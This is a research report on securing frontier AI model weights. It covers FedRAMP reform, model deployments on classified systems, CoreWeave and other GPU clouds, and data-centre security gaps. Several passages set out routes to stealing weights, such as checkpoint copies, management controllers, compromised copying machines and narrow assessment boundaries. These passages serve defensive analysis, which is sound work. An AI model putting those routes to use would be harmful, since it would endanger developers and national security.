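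A neocloud that runs its own data centres faces a further obstacle, because the pilot is only for services that run on another company's approved cloud. FedRAMP left companies with their own physical infrastructure out of the first three phases of 20x and plans to write rules for them in 2027. This seems to be a change of plan, since MeriTalk reported that Waterman had earlier expected the pilot to focus on very large infrastructure providers. While preparing the new rules, FedRAMP will talk directly only with certified providers that have at least 15 recorded agency uses, though newcomers can send written comments.

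The remaining route is Rev5 with an agency sponsor. Cloudflare, which runs a global network that delivers and protects websites, recently reached Class D this way with NIST as its sponsor. In Cloudflare's announcement, *Serving the most critical missions*, Evans, Lianza and Schaeufele write that the service runs on the same machines and software as the company's commercial network. Software controls ensure that Cloudflare inspects and processes the government's traffic only in its American data centres.

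Cloudflare sees this as an advantage, since its government customers get new features without waiting for them to reach a separate cloud. It also shows that Class D does not require separate buildings or a separate network. A GPU company could presumably obtain Class D for a cluster that shares both with ordinary customers, which would be far less isolated than RAND wants at SL5.

A company starting now would have to find an agency that wants its GPUs, complete an assessment and get the agency's signature by 11 June 2027. If it missed that date and the 20x rules for self-run infrastructure were late, it would have no route to Class D until those rules came out. Even then it might have to wait, because FedRAMP has proposed that, after the pilot, providers should hold Class C for six months without any corrective action before moving up to Class D.

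An AI developer should also expect the standard to rise. FedRAMP says 20x Class D will give more assurance than the present version and that few commercial services will invest enough to reach it. Its more detailed proposal in October would require providers to track foreign ownership and influence, although each agency would decide how much to accept. That would bring FedRAMP closer to the review a company needs for a facility clearance, without requiring a classified contract.

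### More evidence and fewer reviewers

FedRAMP lost most of its staff while it was rewriting its rules. Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that the programme had 28 employees left after losing about 50, and that its budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million during fiscal year 2025. Its allocation for the next year was $10 million. Approvals became much faster over the same period. In June 2025, FedRAMP (2025) said it was taking 30 days or less from submission to authorisation and had authorised 104 products that fiscal year.

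Former staff told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. Faster approval alone does not prove this, because many of the products are small and run on clouds that FedRAMP has already examined. The limited staff time is more worrying. FedRAMP contacted 662 certified services in July 2026. If 28 people each worked 1,760 hours a year and only reviewed those services, they would have about 74 hours a year for each one. FedRAMP spent roughly 140 hours a year on GCC High up to October 2023, and the reviewers never got past the email service.

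FedRAMP would answer that good automated evidence needs fewer reviewers. This is probably right for routine upkeep, since software can check thousands of settings every hour, which reviewers could not do by hand. FedRAMP has also become stricter with providers that neglect their duties. Because warnings of a possible attack on Cisco equipment had failed to reach many providers in 2025, it contacted the 662 services to test whether each provider would answer an urgent message. Ten did not, all in Class B or C, and FedRAMP threatened to revoke their certifications within two weeks.

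But answering an email is a very easy test to meet, and the GCC High reviewers were worried about more than upkeep. The provider writes its own automated checks, so if it does not understand where its data goes, the checks will leave out some of the paths and keep passing. An independent reviewer has to notice what is missing, which takes time, expertise and the authority to refuse approval. FedRAMP had some of each in 2023 but still approved GCC High a year later.

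A White House memorandum in 2024 said FedRAMP must be able to review services rigorously and validate providers' encryption. GSA now says FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. ProPublica found that agencies often lack the staff to make that decision. On the evidence so far, the reform is likely to catch more late repairs and careless changes, but the smaller office is less likely to catch a badly designed system. Theft of model weights by a capable state depends more on bad design than on late repairs or careless changes.

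A frontier AI developer might do the missing work better than many agencies, since it employs security engineers and would be renting one cluster instead of comparing hundreds of services. It could make its contract conditional on seeing the evidence behind the certification, including the reasons for accepting each weakness. It would also benefit from the government's power to punish false claims, because a provider that gives the government and the developer the same documents risks criminal prosecution if it lies in them. A developer acting alone would mostly have to rely on its contract. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security and hiding its defects from assessors. She has pleaded not guilty.

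## Frontier models already held on classified systems

Several AI developers' models already run on classified systems. Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Top Secret cloud in 2024, and OpenAI delivered the weights of a later model to a nuclear weapons laboratory in 2025. But in the confirmed cases, the developer had first trained the model elsewhere, and the original weights remained there after a copy went behind the air gap.

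### From GPT-4 to the agreements of 2026

Microsoft announced the GPT-4 deployment on 7 May 2024. It wanted intelligence agencies to use the model on top-secret information, and a senior executive said that no major language model had run fully cut off from the internet before, according to Manson (2024). DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024) reported that Defense Department staff could use the tool only once it was accredited, although the cloud region already had its own approvals.

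Anthropic's Claude was also deployed on the Defense Department's classified networks and was one of the only large language models approved for them, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reported that the department used Claude largely through Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir. Amazon's classified regions may have held the weights, since Amazon is one of Anthropic's cloud suppliers, but the evidence for this is weaker than for GPT-4's deployment in Microsoft's cloud.

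That arrangement collapsed in early 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on use for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court. By September, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, according to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A developer that trained its models on a government-accredited site might lose the site as well as the customer in such a dispute.

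Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in late February to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network. On 1 May the department announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Oracle joined later. The department, which now calls itself the War Department, wrote that the agreements cover IL6 and "Impact Level 7". Its guide for cloud providers stops at IL6, and Breaking Defense (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

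These agreements don't prove that any particular model is running on classified systems. The department named no models and gave no dates, and one of the eight companies, Reflection, had not yet released a model. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) could not tell whether the agreements changed much for Amazon and Microsoft, which already worked in classified settings.

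The evidence for OpenAI and xAI is better. Michael said in September that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports on contract papers Biddle obtained through a lawsuit, one of which reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. ChatGPT and Grok also joined GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, in August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). That platform is unclassified, so a model's presence there doesn't show whether it has reached a classified network.

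### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The fullest public account of model weights entering a classified site comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI's weights went onto Venado, a government supercomputer with 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each combine a GPU with an ordinary processor. A company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. No commercial cloud provider is involved, and the Energy Department authorises its own classified systems, so the case does not test IL6 or FedRAMP.

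In January 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to install OpenAI's o1 or a related reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reported that an OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a newer model.

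Venado was then still moving to a classified network, as Los Alamos National Laboratory had always planned, according to the laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), dated 8 May. Vox puts the move in August, while the laboratory's 28 August announcement that o3 was running there dates the move only to "earlier this year" (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). On Vox's dates, researchers used o3 for general science for about three months before Venado joined the secure network, so the briefcases went to a guarded government site but probably not yet to a classified system.

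OpenAI has not published o3's size. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a single solid-state drive. Carrying the drives by hand let OpenAI avoid sending the weights over a network or opening a connection that an attacker could use later. But somebody first had to copy the weights from OpenAI's own systems onto the drives. A thief who had compromised that person, or the computer that made the copy, would not have had to face the armed guards. The public accounts don't describe this step or state whether OpenAI encrypted the drives.

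Scientists at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, use the model from their desktop computers. Livermore is in California, more than 800 miles from Los Alamos, so a closed network can still cover a large area. The scientists only need to send questions and read answers, which doesn't require access to the weight files. Venado's system administrators presumably can reach those files. The risk of theft depends more on the rules for these few administrators than on the number of users, and those rules are not public.

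OpenAI has much less control over this copy than over its commercial ones. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI's engineers cannot monitor or update the model from their offices, and a new version would presumably need another delivery. But OpenAI researchers with clearances would review selected uses and advise on safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

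OpenAI negotiated a larger role for itself at the Defense Department. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, it deploys only through the cloud and keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers, programs that check how people use the model. OpenAI also says its own cleared engineers will help the government, with cleared safety researchers involved. On an isolated network, those engineers would presumably have to install each new classifier through an inspected route like the one Amazon uses for patches.

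OpenAI presents the cloud-only rule as a way to keep its models out of autonomous weapons, which might carry a model on board. The rule also helps against theft, because it keeps the weights out of equipment that an enemy could capture.

Moving Venado behind the air gap cut off a number of scientific projects, which is a large part of why Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. A commercial developer that isolated a cluster would face the same problem, since researchers who could not enter the site would need GPUs elsewhere.

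### Hosting, fine-tuning and training

All of these deployments are examples of hosting, which means running a finished model. A hosted model can read a secret document and answer questions about it, but its weights stay the same. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, which changes the weights. Training from scratch produces a new model, starting from random weights, and typically takes months on a very large cluster.

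| Activity | What the site must bring in | Effect on the weights | Public evidence from classified systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Finished weights and the software to run them | None | Several frontier models |
| Fine-tuning on classified data | Finished weights and a classified dataset | They change and may absorb secrets | Plans, but no confirmed case with a frontier model |
| Training from scratch | A huge dataset and training code that changes often | The site produces them | No confirmed case with a frontier model |

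The Defense Department wants to move on to fine-tuning. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the department was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the plan, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data centre would combine a copy of an existing model with the classified data, which the department would still own. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department would first test the method on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

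Earlier contracts for training on classified data covered only older computer vision models, which interpret images. The plan therefore has a precedent, but only with much smaller and simpler systems. Amazon also intends its planned government expansion to allow training, and CoreWeave plans a classified training service.

Fine-tuning a model on intelligence reports could embed their contents in the weights, and someone who asked the model the right questions or obtained the weights might be able to extract them. The fine-tuned weights would then presumably be classified, so the developer could not take them back to its commercial clusters. It would have to leave behind any improvement that it could not reproduce with unclassified data.

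The weapons laboratories are preparing for similar work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype for "federated" training built by Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data. Software collects the three sets of weights, averages them and sends the result back for the next round, so the datasets never leave their sites. The laboratories had to agree on rules for exchanging weights, which can carry traces of the training data. Si Hammond of NNSA said the agency would need to keep training and retraining models on its classified datasets. That explains the prototype's purpose but doesn't establish that the laboratories have used it on classified data.

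Vox calls the results of old nuclear tests "training data" for AI at Los Alamos. The laboratory may well train specialised models on them, but that wording is not evidence that anyone has fine-tuned o3, which the laboratory describes only as running on Venado.

A developer can also adapt a model for classified use without any classified data, by fine-tuning it on a commercial cluster and delivering the result. The Defense Department seems to have wanted something like this. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that calls for a special version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

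There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model from scratch on a classified system. Venado illustrates the difference in scale between classified systems and frontier training. If each of its 2,560 GPUs had a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and achieved 40 per cent of that in practice, together they would perform about 9 × 10^22 operations a day. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so Venado would need more than seven months to repeat it if it did nothing else. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, and frontier models have since needed far more computing.

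Los Alamos can also use its finished weights unchanged for months, so the hosting cases don't show how a site would handle the constant code changes and repairs of a training run.

### The second copy

When OpenAI's representative brought the briefcases to Los Alamos, OpenAI was already serving o3 to paying customers from commercial data centres. The armed escort protected one copy of the model's weights, but many other machines held the same weights with weaker protection, so a spy who wanted o3 had no reason to attack a nuclear weapons laboratory.

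The arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the chance that a given attacker steals the weights from the developer's commercial clusters, and *q* the chance that the attacker steals them from the accredited site. If the two are independent, the chance of losing the weights is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

which is never less than *p*. With illustrative values of 30 per cent for the commercial clusters and 2 per cent for the accredited site, the total is 31.4 per cent. Adding the accredited copy makes theft slightly more likely. The developer gets the benefit of the 2 per cent only if it removes the other copies or protects them equally well.

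The main purpose of the government's deployments is to protect its own data. An analyst can type a secret into an isolated model without sending it to the developer's servers. Other copies of the model don't affect this protection, even when the weights are openly available, as they are for the Nemotron models at the centre of NVIDIA's agreement with the department.

Fine-tuning on classified data would create weights that exist only inside the accredited site, so its security would protect the model as well as the questions users ask it. But a thief could still steal the original model from a commercial cluster. The thief would probably get most of the model's general ability, though not the classified knowledge. People worried about the theft of frontier models mainly want to keep that general ability from foreign states.

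Commercial copies are also hard to give up because people get more done with them. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The official was describing GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. A Top Secret network would presumably be more restrictive.

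An accredited training site would add the most protection for a model that its developer had not yet released. If the developer trained the model there from the start and kept every checkpoint and backup inside, there would be no copy elsewhere to steal. The developer might later want to sell access to the model or let its own staff use it outside the site. It would then have to either serve the model from inside, over a connection with too little bandwidth for anyone to smuggle the weights out, or bring its commercial clusters up to a similar standard.

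## CoreWeave Federal and the other GPU clouds: what they have and what they lack

Many of the commercial clusters that would have to reach a similar standard belong to neoclouds. CoreWeave, probably the best known of them, counts nine of the ten leading AI model developers among its customers. It has also announced a business to serve the United States government and a plan to run its cloud inside SCIFs, but by mid-November 2026 it had claimed no government approval for either.

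### CoreWeave's plans and its approvals

On 28 October 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced plans to enter the federal market through a new business, CoreWeave Federal. The business would adapt CoreWeave's commercial cloud to government rules, pursue FedRAMP and other authorisations, and sell to agencies and defence contractors. CoreWeave gave no target date, FedRAMP class or Impact Level, and named no sponsoring agency. It claimed some experience with government customers through its purchase of Weights & Biases, whose software records and compares training runs.

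CoreWeave had to build its federal compliance team from scratch. In one job notice, it sought a *Federal Compliance, Security Technical Program Manager* to be a "founding member" of the team, on $143,000 to $210,000 a year. Candidates needed at least four years' work on federal security programmes such as FedRAMP. Experience with IL4 or IL5 was optional, and CoreWeave did not mention IL6 or ICD 503 in the notice, so it seems to have been preparing for unclassified work first.

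On 30 July 2026, CoreWeave and Leidos, a defence and intelligence contractor with more than 50,000 employees, announced CoreWeave's plan for classified work. CoreWeave would put its computers, network, storage and scheduling software in data centres accredited as sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), where intelligence agencies and the Defense Department could train models as well as run them (CoreWeave, 2026). Leidos would connect the service to the agencies' work, support its accreditation, handle cyber operations and deal with customers.

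The companies described all of this as intentions. They named no site, customer, price, number of GPUs or opening date, and said the design would depend on the agencies' missions and on federal funding priorities. CoreWeave's filing says the arrangement depends on definitive agreements that had not yet been signed, according to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026). Even so, CoreWeave's shares rose more than 11 per cent in one morning on the news, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Shares Jump 11% as Leidos Partnership Opens Door*.

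The planned capacity is also only for government work, so an AI developer presumably could not rent it to train a commercial model. CoreWeave would still learn how to run its software in a closed building.

The Marketplace, FedRAMP's public list of cloud services, had 648 entries on 11 May 2026, and CoreWeave was not among them. The list includes services that agencies do not yet use. Cloudflare's High service, for instance, was listed with no agency authorisations and has since reached Class D. CoreWeave had therefore probably not reached the public stage of the FedRAMP process by May.

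CoreWeave could have joined the list since then. But in mid-November, more than a year after announcing its federal business, it still stated on its federal web page that it "plans to enter the federal market". Companies often leave old text on their websites, so this is weak evidence on its own, but a company that had won an authorisation would almost certainly advertise it.

### The claim that no neocloud has FedRAMP approval

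Spheron's buyer's guide *FedRAMP GPU Cloud for AI* (2026) claimed in mid-2026 that no neocloud or other GPU rental specialist held an active FedRAMP authorisation. Spheron, a GPU reseller, competes with the companies it describes, so it has a reason to play down their progress, but it admits that it has no authorisation either.

The Marketplace supports the claim. In May, it did not list CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe, Nebius or Together AI, the five most relevant here of the nine GPU clouds Spheron names. Spheron's description of CoreWeave Federal as "listed as pursuing" authorisation is misleading, because it sounds like an official status when any company can announce that it is pursuing FedRAMP.

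Some other companies come close enough to cause confusion:

- Rescale sells a platform for running large simulations and AI workloads. Rescale (2022) announced a FedRAMP Moderate authorisation from the Energy Department in April 2022. A loose definition of "GPU cloud" might include it, but its product is mainly software that sends work to other companies' machines.
- Akamai, which is best known for delivering websites quickly, also has a general cloud that rents out GPUs. Akamai Cloud was on the May list with no agency authorisations, so Akamai may get there before any neocloud does.
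- OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, both had products on the list under the newer 20x rules. In November Perplexity became the first company to get a full 20x Class C certification, as reported by Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. The first phases of 20x were closed to companies that run their own data centres, so these approvals say little about how a GPU landlord would fare.

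The claim is therefore correct for companies whose main business is renting out their own GPU clusters, at least up to May 2026, and nothing public since then contradicts it. Other companies do offer GPUs under FedRAMP High. Spheron points out that Oracle's government cloud includes servers with eight NVIDIA H100s each, which customers can combine into clusters. But the H100 dates from 2022, and Spheron warns that such capacity is scarce at all four hyperscalers.

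A buyer can check a seller's claim on the FedRAMP Marketplace, where each service's page now shows whether the provider is still fixing problems found in a review and whether it is under a corrective action plan.

### Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius

Of these three, Lambda has the longest history with the government. In a datasheet, Lambda claims that federal agencies have relied on it since 2012. It offers to work with them through cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a federal laboratory and a company share staff, equipment and results but the laboratory does not pay the company. Lambda's *From CRADA to production in record time* promotes moving from such an agreement to regular use, on shared clusters or a private cloud. The clusters in the datasheet have 16 to 2,048 GPUs, so the largest has about a twentieth of the 40,000 in the hypothetical 100 MW hall.

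Lambda's stated security credential is SOC 2 Type II, an audit in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The company largely writes those controls itself, to meet general criteria. A SOC 2 report can show, for example, that a company promptly removes former employees' accounts. SOC 2 doesn't require the company to meet the FedRAMP High baseline, and no government official has to accept the result.

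Crusoe builds very large sites, including the campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs clusters for OpenAI. In July 2024, Crusoe announced a SOC 2 Type II report for its cloud service (Crusoe, 2024). A developer that trains in a Crusoe building but rents the computers from another company would need to ask whether the report covers the building or the computers.

According to Spheron, Nebius also has only commercial audits. It is based in Amsterdam and grew out of Yandex, the Russian internet company, so the government would have more to examine in a foreign ownership review.

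### The seven elements

The table covers the main things Amazon and Microsoft have for their classified regions. "Announced" means a company has stated a plan, and "unknown" means public evidence doesn't show whether a company has the item. For example, a company may well have cleared staff without advertising it.

| Element | CoreWeave | Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff | Unknown | Unknown | CoreWeave's job notice requires eligibility under export rules but no clearance |
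| Facility clearance | Unknown | Unknown | CoreWeave's federal announcements do not mention one |
| Accredited building | Announced | Unknown | CoreWeave plans to use SCIF data centres but has named none |
| Air-gapped control software | Announced, by implication | Unknown | A classified service would need it; CoreWeave has not described a working version |
| Assessed control baseline (FedRAMP) | Announced | Absent | None of the four was on the Marketplace in May 2026; all have commercial audits, according to Spheron |
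| Continuous monitoring for the government | Absent | Absent | FedRAMP's reporting duties begin after approval |
| Government sponsor | Unknown | Unknown | CoreWeave has named none; Lambda's agency customers are not necessarily sponsors |

No company in the table has an entry confirmed as "present". The two FedRAMP rows are the most certain, because FedRAMP publishes its approvals. The clearance rows are the least certain, but an AI developer negotiating with one of these companies could fill them in by asking.

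Clearances, accredited buildings and classified contracts depend on one another, so CoreWeave would need several of them at about the same time. That is one reason to bring in a contractor that presumably already has most of them.

### Why the gaps exist

Until recently, neoclouds had little reason to seek government approval. Their customers were AI developers and other private companies, which accepted commercial audits and, according to Spheron, never required FedRAMP. Amazon had a paying intelligence customer before it installed anything in 2013, whereas CoreWeave has a large commercial business but has announced no government contract.

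Neoclouds also often lease their data centres, which makes accreditation harder because the landlord may employ the guards, keep the entry records and maintain the generators and cooling. To show an assessor who entered the building last March, the neocloud would then have to get the records from the landlord, who may have other tenants and may never have agreed to share those records. Some neoclouds use converted bitcoin mines, whose builders probably kept no records of the kind an accrediting official expects.

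A neocloud that leases its site can still be approved. DataBank, which rents out data-centre space, had a cloud service on the Marketplace in May with two agency authorisations. But the neocloud needs to negotiate inspections, background checks and control of the site before it signs, because a landlord who already has a long lease has little reason to agree to them later. A SCIF would require much more, because the landlord's technicians would need clearances or escorts.

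Neoclouds also have few employees for the amount of equipment they run. CoreWeave's profile beside the job notice lists 1,450 employees, though that may be out of date. The staffing estimate for the 100 MW hall was 113 people, or 183 with two experts in each of ten fields always present, which would be 8 to 13 per cent of CoreWeave's workforce. They would not all have to be CoreWeave employees, but the company would have to find, vet and supervise them.

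Money is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. The 113 staff would cost about $23 million a year, or 2.6 per cent of the roughly $876 million that 40,000 GPUs in constant use would earn at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

If an inspection kept the finished hall closed for three months, the operator would lose about $216 million in rent, more than nine years of the staff bill. A neocloud that had borrowed to buy the GPUs would still owe interest during those months. International Business Times reported that CoreWeave had net losses and high interest costs as it raced to open new capacity.

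CoreWeave had passed 1 GW of active power by the first quarter of 2026 and had contracts for more than 3.5 GW, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects more than 8 GW by 2030. Reaching that by the end of the decade would take about 120 MW of new capacity a month, more than one hall of the hypothetical size. If every new hall counted as a change that requires FedRAMP's 30 business days' notice, CoreWeave would always have at least one notice pending. It could avoid this by keeping only a few sites inside the FedRAMP boundary, but then most of its customers' weights would be outside it.

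Most of the delay in getting FedRAMP authorization now comes from what the provider has to do before final approval, including writing the security plan, passing the assessment and finding a sponsor. At the start of fiscal year 2025, final approval itself took more than a year, and sometimes nearly two (FedRAMP, 2025), but by the middle of 2025 it took about a month. For Class D, a company that runs its own data centres has until 11 June 2027 to apply under the older rules, and in mid-November 2026 CoreWeave had less than seven months left.

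### Where the newer companies have an advantage

Assessors have much less to review in a GPU cloud than in a general cloud or a set of office services like GCC High. CoreWeave's plan for the SCIFs covers computers, network, storage and the software that schedules work on them. Adding sign-in, logging and billing might bring the total to a dozen or so services, compared with the 137 Microsoft once had at FedRAMP High. Because CoreWeave was founded in 2017, it should also still employ people who know why its software works as it does.

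CoreWeave could reduce this further by choosing a narrow FedRAMP boundary. According to guidance from CMS, the federal health insurance agency, a boundary can cover all or part of a provider's stack. CoreWeave might leave out Weights & Biases and the other software companies it has bought.

But a narrow boundary protects the weights only if they stay inside it. Researchers often use experiment-tracking software to save checkpoints as well as results. If CoreWeave had left the service storing those checkpoints out of the assessment, a thief could copy the model from there without accessing the approved part of the cloud. The developer would have to keep checkpoints out of that service or insist that CoreWeave include it in the assessment.

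Newer software also makes it easier to limit what the provider itself can do. In October 2026 CoreWeave announced a "Zero Trust AI Framework", intended to leave customers less dependent on CoreWeave's honesty. A customer's weights would pass through it roughly like this:

1. The weights sit in CoreWeave's storage in encrypted form. The customer keeps the key in its own system, which may be in another cloud.
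2. Before a server can use them, it produces attestation, a report signed by a chip in the server on what hardware and software it is running. The customer's key system can check this report and refuse to release the key if anything is wrong.
3. CoreWeave encrypts the data as it moves across its backbone, the network that links its sites.
4. The server decrypts the weights and works on them in memory.
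5. If a CoreWeave engineer needs access to the server, the customer approves it for a stated purpose, and the access ends when the job does.

The fourth step is the weak one because a model's weights are readable in GPU memory during training, and holding the key elsewhere doesn't protect them there. NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to protect them by encrypting the memory and blocking access even by the machine's administrators. CoreWeave only "intends" to offer it across processors, GPUs and the fast links between them, starting with selected servers. Until then, an engineer with approved access to a server might be able to read the weights on it.

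Even so, the approval step improves on Microsoft's escort arrangement because the customer decides on requests for access, whereas Microsoft had its own employee review them. An AI developer is more likely than a staffing company's escort to notice that a repair doesn't require a copy of the latest checkpoint. This description of the protections comes from CoreWeave itself, so a developer should want an independent team to attack them before it relies on them.

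Confidential computing could eventually reduce the number of people a developer has to trust at a rented site. The site would still need guards and cleared staff, because someone with physical access to the hardware for long enough can attack it in ways a remote intruder can't.

Some neocloud campuses have a single tenant. A hyperscaler's ordinary region has thousands of customers, and a large part of its security effort goes into keeping them apart. An AI developer that rents a whole campus avoids that problem and can ask for its own fence, guards and entry rules. It could also have its own copy of the control software, which would remove the danger of a shared sign-in system. But a spy who wants that developer's models knows exactly which campus to study.

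### Hiring an integrator or building the capability

CoreWeave has chosen to enter classified work through Leidos, an integrator, which is a contractor that combines other companies' products into a system for the government and is responsible for making it work. Leidos knows the agencies and the accreditation process, and presumably has cleared people to assign. CoreWeave can therefore start before it has a large cleared workforce of its own.

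Leidos may also be able to solve CoreWeave's sponsorship problem. If an agency hired Leidos to provide AI computing and Leidos subcontracted the work to CoreWeave, Leidos could presumably sponsor CoreWeave for a facility clearance, and CoreWeave could then start clearing its engineers. An agency would still have to sign and pay for the first contract.

The arrangement has much the same weakness as Microsoft's use of escorts. Leidos's operators would have the clearances, but the engineers who understood the code would work for CoreWeave outside the SCIF, so an operator might install a fix without being able to judge it. Leidos's staff are likely to be far better qualified than Microsoft's escorts were, but they would need months of training on CoreWeave's software to judge the fixes themselves, and CoreWeave changes that software often.

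Doing everything in-house would keep knowledge and authority in the same team. It would also take longest, because CoreWeave would have to find its own government customer, hire people with clearances and learn the accreditation process by trial and error. Amazon and Microsoft could afford to do this with profits from other businesses. CoreWeave has a $99.4 billion backlog of commercial orders, and any data hall it held back for a government customer that might not come would delay them. The Next Web expects CoreWeave's classified business to be tiny by comparison.

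Some contractors sell ready-made FedRAMP compliance. stackArmor, for example, has a FedRAMP High environment called The Armory, where software companies can run their products and reuse its security controls, as described in ExecutiveBiz's *stackArmor Gains FedRAMP High Authorization for The Armory*. This wouldn't help a neocloud much, because using The Armory means running on Google Cloud's hardware, and a neocloud sells the use of its own.

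A mixture of integrator and neocloud staff seems best for a commercial training site. Of the 113 people in the staffing estimate, an integrator could supply the 53 who guard the site, watch the network for intruders, run the power and cooling, and escort visitors. These jobs resemble work defence contractors already do. The neocloud should employ the other 60, who repair the servers and administer the systems that hold the weights, because they need to understand its equipment and software well enough to check one another.

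Only part of an integrator's experience would carry over to such a site. A commercial site would have no classified contract, so Leidos could not use clearances to decide whom to admit, and no accrediting official would inspect its work. Leidos could still apply the same construction plan, entry rules and search procedures under a private contract.

AI developers are in a good position to ask CoreWeave for security terms. The Next Web reported that much of CoreWeave's backlog comes from a few customers, including Meta, which has committed $21 billion, and Anthropic, which has a multi-year deal. Customers of that size can write staffing rules, inspection rights and independent test attacks on the site into their contracts before CoreWeave signs the lease on its next building.

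## The SL5 standard: classified-cloud rules rewritten for AI training

FedRAMP High and IL6 were written for ordinary government computing and fit badly when tens of thousands of GPUs work on one job. This makes them an imperfect model for a developer choosing security terms for its contract with a GPU cloud. Early in 2026, a think tank catalogued the mismatches, and the SL5 Task Force published a draft standard that tries to adapt the rules for classified systems to AI training.

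### Where existing standards fit badly

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviews how SP 800-53, SOC 2 and other common standards would apply to a single-owner, single-tenant site that trains frontier models. The foundation considers many of the existing controls essential and wants to build on them, but it found that they give too little guidance for training sites in six areas.

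Existing standards rely on firewalls at the data centre's border and at a few internal boundaries, on the assumption that the important traffic enters or leaves the data centre. In a training cluster, nearly all the traffic moves between GPUs inside it. If each of the 40,000 GPUs in the hypothetical 100 MW hall had a 400 Gbit/s connection, their combined capacity would be 16 million Gbit/s. Inspecting traffic at that rate would take 16,000 firewalls, each handling 1,000 Gbit/s, and the delay from inspection would slow the training run. GPU networks also commonly let one machine write directly into another's memory, bypassing the operating system, where security software usually runs.

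Each server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even when the server is off. At four GPUs per server, the hall would have 10,000 of these controllers. An attacker who reached their network could take over server after server without touching the GPUs' network. The foundation wants operators to isolate the management network and treat it as one of the most sensitive on the site. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), also discusses threats to these controllers.

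Firmware is the built-in software a device needs to start and run. GPUs, network cards and switches all have it, and a malicious version can survive when staff wipe a server. Few companies make these parts, so a buyer has little power to demand changes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, which gives attackers another way in.

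Checkpoints let a run resume after a fault, but each is also a portable copy of the model. A run that saved one every hour for 100 days would make 2,400 copies, any one of which would be enough for a thief. An attacker who altered a checkpoint could also sabotage the model when the run resumed from it. The foundation thinks current standards don't protect checkpoint storage well enough, and it wants operators to restrict access to that storage as strictly as access to their most privileged systems.

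Tools that detect intruders on an office network may not keep up with a cluster, for much the same reason as firewalls. A security team can disconnect a suspicious office computer with little disruption, but disconnecting a few servers may halt a whole training run. At $100,000 an hour, a 12-hour investigation of a false alarm in the hypothetical hall would waste $1.2 million. Staff would therefore be tempted to wait for better evidence, which would give a real thief more time to copy the weights. Companies also lack common terms for events such as the theft of weights or the poisoning of a run, which makes it harder to plan for them.

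The last gap is protection against physical attacks, including spying through stray signals. The foundation found that data-centre standards rarely recommend enough of it unless the site is classified.

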